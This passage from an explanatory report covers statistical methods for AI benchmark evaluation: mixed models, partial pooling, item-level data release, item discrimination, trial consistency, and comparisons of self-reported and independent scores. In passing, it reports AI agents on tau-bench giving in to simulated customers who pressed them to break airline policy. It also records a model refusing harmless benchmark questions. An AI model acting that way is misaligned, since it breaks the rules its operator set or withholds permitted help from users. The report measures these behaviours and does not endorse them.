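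The evaluator estimates β and the abilities as fixed numbers, but treats the item terms and interactions as random draws from bell curves centered on zero, and estimates the widths of those curves from the data. This method is called a generalized linear mixed model, where "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed and random terms. The version above assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally well. More elaborate versions drop this assumption.

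Because the item terms are draws from a distribution, the equation also covers items that nobody has written yet. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages p over the distribution of item easiness. Suppose β + aₘ is 1 for some language model, item easiness has a standard deviation of 2, and there are no interactions. The model has a 73% chance on an average item but a generalized accuracy of only about 65%, because hard items lower its chance by more than easy items can raise it before it reaches 100%.

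### NIST's study of 22 language models

Keller and colleagues applied such models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of general knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar accuracies but very different intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula gave much wider intervals than methods based on repeated trials. For generalized accuracy, the simple formula again gave the widest intervals and the mixed model gave the narrowest, with averaging over repeated trials in between.

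The fit also estimates the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for these 22 models. Questions that their writers had labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had nearly the same median difficulty for the models. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Evaluators can also use the estimates to choose which questions to inspect for faults.

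A mixed model can also split the variance of the scores into variance between questions and variance within them. NIST used this split to find that consistency differed between the table problems and the logic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, although the averages were near 83% on both. For right-or-wrong answers, the total variance of a single answer depends only on the average, and here it is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. The simple formula therefore gives the same standard error for both tasks if they have equally many questions. An evaluator with money for more runs would learn more from repeating the logic questions than the table questions, because most of the error on the table questions comes from differences between questions, which only new questions can reduce.

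### Rankings that more items cannot settle

The same method can separate a language model's contribution from that of its scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted mixed models to 29,923 agent runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with added terms for the scaffold and its interactions. They then estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks language models:

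reliability = σ²_M/(σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_I + σ²_MS/n_S + σ²_e/(n_I × n_S))

Here the signal is σ²_M, the variance between language models that persists across items and scaffolds. The other variances are noise: σ²_IM comes from models that do unusually well on particular items, σ²_MS from models that suit particular scaffolds, and σ²_e from everything else. The numbers of items and scaffolds are n_I and n_S. A reliability of 1 would mean the ranking contains no noise.

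All nine benchmarks reliably rank complete systems, each a language model with its scaffold, with reliability values from 0.935 to 0.994. For ranking the language models themselves, the values run from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding items helps little, because the term σ²_MS/n_S does not depend on the number of items, n_I. Even with infinitely many items, no benchmark's reliability would rise by more than about 0.10, and that of Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. An ordinary confidence interval around each system's score would keep shrinking as items were added, and readers could easily mistake this for growing evidence about which language model is best.

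Spreading items over more benchmarks is the cheaper remedy. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of items, using nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of the overall ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that 14 items per benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full leaderboard.

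These figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the fitted model at least shows that uncertainty. For Online-Mind2Web, its estimate of how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models is 0.151, with a 95% credible interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

### Partial pooling and priors

Many evaluations cover several domains with few items in each. An evaluator could analyze every domain alone, which gives erratic results, or merge them all, which hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise: it moves each domain's score toward the overall average, and moves it further when the domain has less data. In its simplest form,

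estimate = w × domain average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ²/(τ² + s²/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across domains, s² is the variance of a single answer and n is the number of items in the domain. Suppose the overall average is 60%, τ is 10 points and s² is 0.24. If a language model gets 9 out of 10 items right in one domain, w is 0.29 and the estimate is about 69%. If it gets 900 out of 1,000 right, w is 0.98 and the estimate is about 89%.

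*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) applies this idea on the log-odds scale, with domains, subdomains and language models as nested levels. The method is Bayesian, so each unknown quantity needs a prior, including the spread between domains. It produces credible intervals, which suit decisions about thresholds. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model passes 25% on a dangerous task, and the model succeeds on 26 of 100 items. The point estimate is above the threshold. A Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives about a 62% chance that the true score is above 25%, which is a better basis for the decision.

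For large benchmarks, however, the examples that Luettgau and colleagues give show little gain from pooling. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. The HiBayES intervals are 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%, almost the same as ordinary 95% intervals for the same data, which are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues describe conventional error bars as too narrow in comparison with the HiBayES intervals, but the bars they plot extend only one standard error to each side.

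The two approaches do differ on the overall score. A plain average of all 8,025 answers is about 78%, because most of the items test reasoning, while HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two domains. An evaluator could get the same midpoint by averaging the domain scores, with a conventional 95% interval of about 1.5 points to either side. The HiBayES interval is much wider, spanning both domains' intervals, because the fitted model treats coding and reasoning as a sample of two from a larger population of domains. Both intervals can be right, since they estimate different quantities, but two domains provide little evidence about all the others, so the width of the HiBayES interval depends heavily on the priors.

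Priors matter most when data are scarce, which is where HiBayES is supposed to help most. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, lists reliable evaluation with smaller datasets among the method's practical benefits, and the paper recommends it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The example is GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants. Each language model attempted each task about 10 times in a given setting, but the whole dataset has 11,650 observations. This example shows that pooling can handle a few trials per task when there are many tasks, but it doesn't show how the method would perform with fewer than 20 results in total.

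In that situation the prior could decide the result. One prior in the Claude example puts the spread between domains at around 0.1 in log-odds or less, which is about 2.5 points near a score of 50%. The actual scores were 37 points apart, and thousands of answers were enough to override the prior. With only 20 answers per domain and a spread of 0.1, the pooling formula would give each domain's own result a weight of at most 5%, and the two estimates would be nearly equal. Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions are better evidence for pooling, though the fitted model matched the process that generated the data.

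The GAIA example makes a stronger case for modeling as a way to explain results. The language models tended to pass all their attempts at a task or fail them all, much like model B. Luettgau and colleagues compared a standard statistical model with one that gives each combination of task, language model and setting its own success rate, drawn from a flexible distribution. The second statistical model predicted the data better. It also separated the effect of reasoning effort from that of task difficulty, which an overall average could not have done. More reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini at all levels of difficulty, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

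To test whether two language models perform equivalently, evaluators should calculate the credible interval for the difference in performance and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter. The HiBayES paper instead treats two models as equivalent if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. Evaluators should not follow this rule, because a model tested on ten items has such a wide interval that it would count as equivalent to many others simply for lack of data.

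### Whether narrower intervals are justified

One objection to the mixed model is that its intervals are narrower only because the evaluator added assumptions. NIST acknowledges that its mixed models "require additional assumptions but further increase precision". Part of the gain can come from assuming that item difficulties follow a single bell curve for all the language models, so that every result helps to estimate the curve's width. If that assumption is wrong, the interval may be too narrow. Keller and colleagues tested the method in simulations as well as on real results, and NIST limits its conclusion to mixed models that are "well specified".

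Supporters of a fitted model can fairly reply that the simple formula also has assumptions, including that the items are independent draws from one population, and that writing out a model at least opens its assumptions to challenge. But this does not show that the extra assumptions hold. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a specific doubt. The mixed model above belongs to item response theory, a branch of exam statistics whose standard tools come from human testing. AI benchmarks typically have far more items and fewer test-takers, whose abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve.

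Official conclusions already depend on fitted statistical models. CAISI (2026), the NIST center that evaluates AI systems, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was about 8 months behind the frontier. It used a capability scale inspired by item response theory, on which a 200-point gain triples the odds of solving a task, for example raising the chance of success from 50% to 75%. Readers who want to rely on the 8-month estimate need to know how much it changes under other reasonable fits.

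### Items that are not random draws

A mixed model treats items as draws from a population, but few benchmark builders sample items at random. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) states the usual condition for generalizing from a benchmark, which is that the items must be independent samples from one fixed distribution. Fitting a curve to the difficulties of hand-picked items does not make them a random sample.

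Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes generalizing to new items written under the same rules from projecting to a different task. A high score on questions about supplied legal texts fits both the description "good at legal reasoning" and the narrower "good at questions about supplied texts". Both descriptions fit every item in the test, but only the first implies good performance when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current law. More items of the original kind cannot show which description is correct, however sophisticated the analysis.

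Evaluators can partly answer this objection by checking their estimates against other tests. Hardy and colleagues compared their ability estimates with the rankings on four agent benchmarks they had left out of the fit. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no association, agreement averaged 0.79, against 0.46 for a plain average of benchmark scores. The fitted estimates did better on all four, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven language models, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The result supports generalizing to other agent benchmarks, but they do not extend it to all real-world uses.

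### Checking someone else's fit

Few readers can judge a mixed model, whereas anyone can recalculate a simple standard error from a score and the number of items. An evaluator could also try several mixed models and publish the one that gives the most flattering result. Advocates of mixed models offer model checks, sensitivity analysis and published code as safeguards.

*Checkers*, a page of the HiBayES documentation, lists the software's built-in model checks. Several are automatic, such as a test of whether separate runs of the fitting algorithm reached the same answer. These detect failed computations, but a badly chosen model can pass them. A more informative check generates artificial results from the fitted model and plots them beside the real ones. For model B, a fit with too narrow a curve of item difficulty would generate many items solved on two of four trials, while the real data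 contain none. The user decides whether the plot is acceptable, so a reader has to see it or trust the evaluator's judgment.

Cross-validation is less subjective because it tests how well a fitted model predicts results left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices using a language model with novices using the internet on five tasks. It used cross-validation to choose between analyzing the tasks separately and partially pooling them. The partially pooled model with a term for each participant's skill predicted the left-out results best.

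Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under different assumptions. Hardy and colleagues varied the priors, the estimation method and the function that links ability to the chance of success, and refitted the model with each benchmark left out in turn. If a conclusion holds under such changes, readers have less need to judge each assumption. They also published their code and data. *HiBayES's Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling Framework for AI Evaluation Statistics*, the software's main page, describes tools that keep a versioned record of the data, code, fit and diagnostics, which would let an auditor retrace an analysis. An outside check requires the item-level results as well as the code, because nobody can refit a mixed model from published averages.

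## The case for releasing item-level results

Refitting a mixed model is one of many analyses that require item-level results. When evaluators publish only an average, an interval or a table of fitted abilities, readers are limited to the questions the evaluators chose. With the full table of responses and scores, readers can recalculate those figures and investigate questions the evaluators never considered. Burnell and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and recommended that evaluators publish every recorded result for each system on each item, along with the item's label and notes on its features, so that outsiders can break the results down in their own way.

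One AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital would want to know that before relying on the system but could not learn it from the overall accuracy, even with a confidence interval. Another system, an image classifier, seemed excellent at recognizing ships and horses until researchers found that it relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source.

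*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that releasing item-level data in a shared format should be the default wherever law and ethics allow. It is mainly concerned with faults in benchmarks. Newer models may score higher than older ones because they are more capable or because their training data included the test items, and the average score could be the same in either case. An average can also hide a faulty question. Analysts have to look at individual items to find these problems.

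### What a useful record holds

Readers can calculate an interval or fit a mixed model from a table of ones and zeros, but to check whether the scores are right, they also need each item, the exact prompt, the settings and the response. OpenEval, the repository that accompanies the position paper, stores the original item separately from the text the model received, because harnesses often adapt items before presenting them.

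Such details can change a score greatly. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA 65B on the MMLU benchmark, 63.7 and 48.8, from evaluators who used different harnesses. The scoring rule matters just as much. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard text if the evaluator averages over tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 8.79 if the average is over whole words. Papers often report either figure as "perplexity".

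For an agent, the final answer is only a small part of the record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a complete transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the instructions, the available tools and any system prompt. The execution is the sequence of actions, tool results and reasoning. The outputs are the final submission and all details of its grading, including what the grader received and the rule it applied.

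NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating agent safety.

### Item difficulty and discrimination

Exam designers have long used two statistics to find bad questions, and both require item-level results. Item difficulty is the average score on an item across all tested models, as a share of the maximum score, so, confusingly, a higher value means an easier item. Item discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on an item and their total scores on the other items. It is high when strong models tend to solve the item and weak models tend to fail it.

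Suppose four models attempt six items:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the four models solved item 6, so its difficulty is 0.5. Its discrimination is the correlation between the models' scores on item 6 and their total scores on the other five items. Those totals are 5, 4, 2 and 1, which differ from their mean of 3 by 2, 1, −1 and −2. The scores on item 6 differ from their mean of 0.5 by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The products of the paired differences add up to −3. The squared differences add up to 10 for the totals and 1 for item 6, so the correlation is −3/√(10 × 1), or about −0.95.

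Item 3 also has a difficulty of 0.5, but the same calculation gives it a discrimination of 0.71. Both items contribute equally to the average score, although only item 3 helps identify the stronger models. Item 6 has a negative discrimination because the models that did best on the other items failed it. The answer key may be wrong, the wording may be ambiguous, or the item may test an ability that the rest of the benchmark does not.

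### What the items in OpenEval revealed

OpenEval contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. One analysis covered 567 MMLU items and 66 models from before November 2023. Models that did better on the rest of the test were more likely to answer item 496 correctly, and the item had a discrimination of 0.84. Items 55 and 374 had discriminations near or below zero, and some stronger models did worse on them than weaker ones.

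Low values are partly due to chance. With 66 models, the estimate for an item unrelated to ability would typically be about 0.12 away from zero, and further if related models succeed and fail together. Some of the 567 items may therefore look bad even though they are sound. An analyst should reread a question with a low value before deciding whether to remove it.

A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, gave mixed results. As its designers had intended, a smaller share of its items had low discrimination than in MMLU, but some still did despite expert review. Many others were already very easy for the 72 recent models in that analysis. The comparison with MMLU is only suggestive, because the two analyses used different models.

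Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tests, is supposed to measure deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, among other facts, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The analysis grouped about 1,000 such items by which models tended to get them right, and the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" formed one group. A second group consisted of 326 of the 332 "wolf" items and three "cat" items, and nearly everything in the third had the answer "mouse" or "cat". If deduction were all that mattered, the groups should have had nothing to do with the answers.

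Some models probably choose certain animals more often, perhaps because of associations in ordinary language, and do well when those animals are correct. So differences in average score on Task 15 partly reflect these tendencies. Some models may still be able to do the deduction, since a model that reasoned perfectly would solve the items in every group. A narrower interval or more items of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

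### One format for many evaluations

Item-level results are much more useful when analysts can combine them across sources. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public collection for evaluation results. By May 2026, it held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 reporting formats. Each record describes one evaluation run and identifies the source, model, settings and results, including whether a higher score is better. A companion file can hold the prompts, responses and scores for individual items, with full tool calls for agents. If two groups report different scores for the same model and benchmark, the collection keeps both.

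The format has room for far more information than evaluators usually supply. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, giving every reporting format equal weight:

| Information | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Benchmark source | 96% |
| Identifier of the scoring measure | 77% |
| Number of samples | 30% |
| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
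| Temperature | 23% |
| Limit on response length | 23% |

A reader cannot calculate even the simplest standard error from an accuracy score without the number of samples. The equal weighting makes some gaps look smaller than they are. When each result is counted individually, 98% of records omit which platform ran the model.

Batzner and colleagues tested what the format could reveal by rerunning three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford project that publishes item-level results, and comparing the scores item by item. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun followed the same procedure but had no items in common, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows and so changed which items were selected. On another, the official records for the open model Pythia contained only empty responses, each scored zero, while the rerun produced actual answers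 and slightly higher scores. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' answers.

A reader with only the averages would have seen three discrepancies and might have attributed them all to chance. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) also compared HELM's scores with those from a second harness. Agreement was high on some benchmarks, including the school mathematics test GSM8K, but on others the two harnesses often graded the same response differently, and sometimes one was consistently more lenient.

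### Consistency across trials

If evaluators run several trials and keep the results separate, readers can see how consistently a model solves each item. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents based on 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. One was GAIA, and the other was a verified set of 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Their measure of consistency is the average over tasks of

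(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of an agent's runs that succeeded on the task. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, so readers need the accuracy as well.

In the earlier example, the consistent model B would score 1 and the erratic model A would ideally score 0. With five runs, A would average 0.2, because it would sometimes get four or five identical results by luck. The measure therefore makes an erratic agent look somewhat more consistent than it is, and only more runs can correct this.

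Consistency was low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues also computed a combined measure of reliability, which included consistency, sensitivity to rewording and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy did, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. These results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

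Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied a stricter test to questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts, 544 in all, and each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the estimated chance that four trials would all succeed is

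c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3)/(6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

One wrong answer in six lowers this from 1 to 1/3, and two lower it to 1/15. Multiplying the values for the four prompts in a family gives the chance of sixteen successes out of sixteen. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% on this family score. Three of the 18 models show how the scores can diverge:

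| Model | Single trial | Four out of four on one prompt | Sixteen out of sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Some of the drop is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance on every trial, it would get all sixteen right in only 70% of families. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Its score hardly changed when it had to answer the same prompt correctly four times, so most of its shortfall came from prompts it nearly always failed. GPT-6 Luna often gave both right and wrong answers to the same prompt. Across all 18 models, consistent and inconsistent failures each accounted for about half of the shortfall. A developer would need to know which kind was more common, since repeating a question and taking the majority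 answer can help only with inconsistent failures.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the 86% does not estimate how models perform on everyday questions. However, most of the models they later evaluated were newer than the panel. The 86% also does not show how models compare with people, because the human volunteers were not asked to answer the same prompt repeatedly. They answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly, below the best models' single-try scores.

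### Transcripts as evidence

Scores for individual trials show where an agent failed but seldom why. Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to investigate the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They started with tasks that agents almost never solved (extreme difficulty) and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often (negative discrimination). They then used language models to assess from the transcripts whether the benchmark had graded them correctly, and checked each flagged task by hand.

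They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official solution contradicted the airline policy the agent had been told to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks an agent would solve five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents.

Removing tasks that agents nearly always fail is bound to raise the average. The two figures imply that agents averaged only 1.6% on the excluded half, so the result holds only if those tasks were faulty. A separate audit found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, which gives some support for the exclusions. Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26 for their study.

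The transcripts also showed that agents with similar scores can behave differently. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their consistency scores on the benchmark were roughly equal. An airline would probably care more about that difference than about a few points of accuracy.

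Transcripts can show that a grader never ran. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined the archives of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where a general-purpose scaffold trailed a benchmark-specific scaffold by 13 points across nine models on the τ-bench airline tasks. The benchmark grades a conversation only if it ends in a particular way, and the general-purpose scaffold often ended it differently. As a result, the grader had scored only 51% of that scaffold's conversations, compared with 98% for the benchmark-specific scaffold, and the leaderboard had recorded the ungraded conversations as failures. Liu graded them from the archive, without rerunning any agents, and the gap disappeared.

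A mixed model fitted to the published scores, like the one Hardy and colleagues fitted to data from this leaderboard, could have attributed the effect of the missing grades to the scaffold. More trials would have made the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

### What release costs

Publishing existing results requires no new calls to a model, since the evaluator has already paid for the responses. The evaluator still has to convert, check and upload the files, but shared software can do much of the conversion. Recreating unpublished results costs far more. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agents or repeated trials.

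Personal concerns may be the stronger deterrents to releasing item-level results. According to Burnell and colleagues, many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish further analyses first. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving each set of results a citable identifier so that its creators get credit, and making release a condition of funding. Some evaluators also have reason to withhold items that could leak into training data or help someone cause harm.

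Repeated trials and transcripts add to the cost of an evaluation. Kelly and colleagues needed 3,264 responses from each model, and a single agent transcript can run to a million tokens. An evaluator with a fixed budget might prefer to spend it on more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a small set of transcripts closely is usually more informative than further runs. In their own study, for example, further runs would have measured more precisely how often agents failed tasks that were faulty.

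### Different answers from the same data

A more serious objection is that two honest analysts could publish opposite conclusions from the same raw data. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters and Liu (2026) regraded stored outputs under different reporting rules and found that the choice of rule alone could move a score by 20.9 points. In some cases it reversed the ranking of leading models.

People sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time in Humanity's First Exam. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless, which gave the model a family score of 63.0%. Counting refusals as correct would raise the score to 67.4%. Neither rule is obviously right for every user, and they published both figures.

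Analysts can also disagree about which items belong in the test. Liu accepted the benchmark's own grading rule and used 41 of the 50 airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues rejected 25 of the 50, so at least 16 of Liu's tasks are ones they considered faulty. Liu's comparison shows how the two scaffolds perform under the same grading rule, but not how well either would serve a real customer.

Using a language model to read the responses still requires judgment. Kelly and colleagues had two models classify the same 1,492 failures. The models agreed on the main cause in 84% of cases, and both attributed nearly three-quarters of wrong answers to errors of visual perception. But one classified 40% of the cases as near misses and the other 32%, so the broad finding is more trustworthy than the exact shares.

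The freedom to choose subgroups of items also leads to false discoveries. If an analyst compares two models on many subgroups, some differences will look significant by chance, just as they do when comparing many pairs of models. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance, correcting for multiple comparisons and using a large and varied set of items. Choosing features in advance is hard to enforce once the data are public, because nobody can tell how many subgroups an analyst tried before reporting one.

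This objection applies at least as strongly to evaluators who publish only an average. They must also decide how to treat refusals, faulty tasks and missing grades, and readers cannot see how much each decision changed the score. With item-level results, a critic can change one rule and recalculate. In a first audit, for example, Liu missed 73 graded conversations by checking for the grader's actions only at the end of each record. Liu later published a correction along with the code.

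Someone still has to check the released results. The leaderboard's archives were already public when Liu examined them, but the errors had remained in its published scores. Its maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added warnings to the site. In early November 2026, the site still showed the original scores beside the warnings, and copies of the archives downloaded earlier had neither the warnings nor the corrected grades.

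## The case for judging by track record

Liu could correct the agent leaderboard because its archives were public and Liu was willing to go through them. Most people who read a benchmark score have neither the records nor the time. They can still ask whether the evaluator's earlier results turned out to be right, much as a patient choosing a surgeon asks how earlier operations went.

The main argument for relying on a track record is that an outside check tests the whole evaluation at once. A group that reruns someone else's evaluation usually changes the harness, prompt and grader, and sometimes the items, whereas a standard error accounts only for variation from the choice of items and the model's randomness. If an evaluator's scores repeatedly hold up in such reruns, its methods probably have no serious faults, and readers can rely on that without knowing which faults to look for. A track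 record is also hard to fake because the deciding evidence comes from other people or later events.

In AI evaluation, "track record" can mean three things: how often outsiders have been able to reproduce a developer's reported scores, how well a forecaster's stated probabilities have matched what happened, and how well scores on a test have predicted models' performance in use. These records are largely independent. For example, a developer's scores can be reproducible even if the test doesn't predict how well models perform in use.

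### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known failed rerun concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024. The benchmark was FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every model then available solved less than 2% of the problems. With o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%", he added, according to BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers, for example to reason for longer.

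Nobody outside OpenAI could check the claimed 25% until the company released o3 four months later. Epoch AI then ran its own test and published the results on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The released model solved about 10% of the problems (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). If each score came from about 290 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points, so chance cannot account for the 15-point gap.

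Differences in set-up can probably explain the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's score. BusinessGhana describes the 25% as a likely upper bound from a version of o3 with more computing power than the one OpenAI sold, and OpenAI explained that it had tuned the released model for speed. The problems may also have differed. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes that Epoch's standard scores come from 290 private problems in a February 2025 version of the benchmark, dated two months after Chen's announcement.

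None of these explanations requires anyone to have reported a false number, and Chen did mention the compute settings. But a customer who took 25% as a guide to the product would have expected a score two and a half times as high as the one it achieved. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems and has exclusive access to a subset of them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that the institute had not explained its relationship with OpenAI clearly enough. Outsiders therefore had more reason than usual to want an independent result.

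### Reported scores against independent ones

One bad case does not make a record. For a broader check, Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions that NIST also used, with its own:

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
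| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No gap is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. But the test was lenient: a developer would have had to overstate its score by 4 to 6 points to fail it. Epoch's standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions, which hardly matters here because both parties used the same 198 questions. A paired comparison would have been more sensitive, for the reasons Miller gives.

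Mistral did not publish a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. When the other seven models are pooled, six of the gaps favor the developer, and the average gap is 1.1 points. Even with Epoch's large standard errors, the 95% interval for that average runs from about −0.9 to 3.1. These developers did not inflate their GPQA scores by 5 points on average, but they may have gained a point or two from favorable settings. Meta's gap is the largest, and the company had also entered a special version of Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard.

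SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) made a larger comparison and found a larger gap. It covers 194 pairs of scores, each pair comparing a developer's score for one model on one benchmark with an outside evaluator's. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. Sam Donahue, who carried out the study as a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research program, writes in *About This Project* that its purpose was to measure the gap between self-reported and independent scores, with a focus on the two countries' capabilities.

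The 5-point figure is less reliable than its narrow interval suggests. Donahue used a language model to match names across three databases and to judge whether two evaluations had comparable set-ups. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and an audit found 27 methodological issues, including a bias toward reasoning versions of models. The same page describes a 0.2-point gap between two scores as typical of the overall average, which contradicts the headline figure. The 194 pairs also share benchmarks, so they provide less information than 194 unrelated pairs would.

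The direction of the gap is easier to believe than its size, because developers choose the settings for their own models and have every reason to choose good ones. But a failed rerun does not show which party chose better settings. Epoch AI warns that decisions at every stage of running a benchmark can affect the result, which makes any two evaluators' scores hard to compare. A reader with no other information can reasonably ignore a developer's claimed lead of less than about 5 points over a rival. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* similarly says that large gaps between models are believable, but that differences in method and selective reporting often outweigh small gaps.

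### Calibration and the Brier score

Readers can't check a claim about the future by rerunning an analysis, but they can eventually compare it with what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance do happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half of all questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to resolve "yes".

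The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. One says 50% every time. The other two sort the events into a likely half, of which 40 happen, and an unlikely half, of which 10 happen, but they state different probabilities:

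| Forecaster | Likely half | Unlikely half | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 5% | 0.18 |

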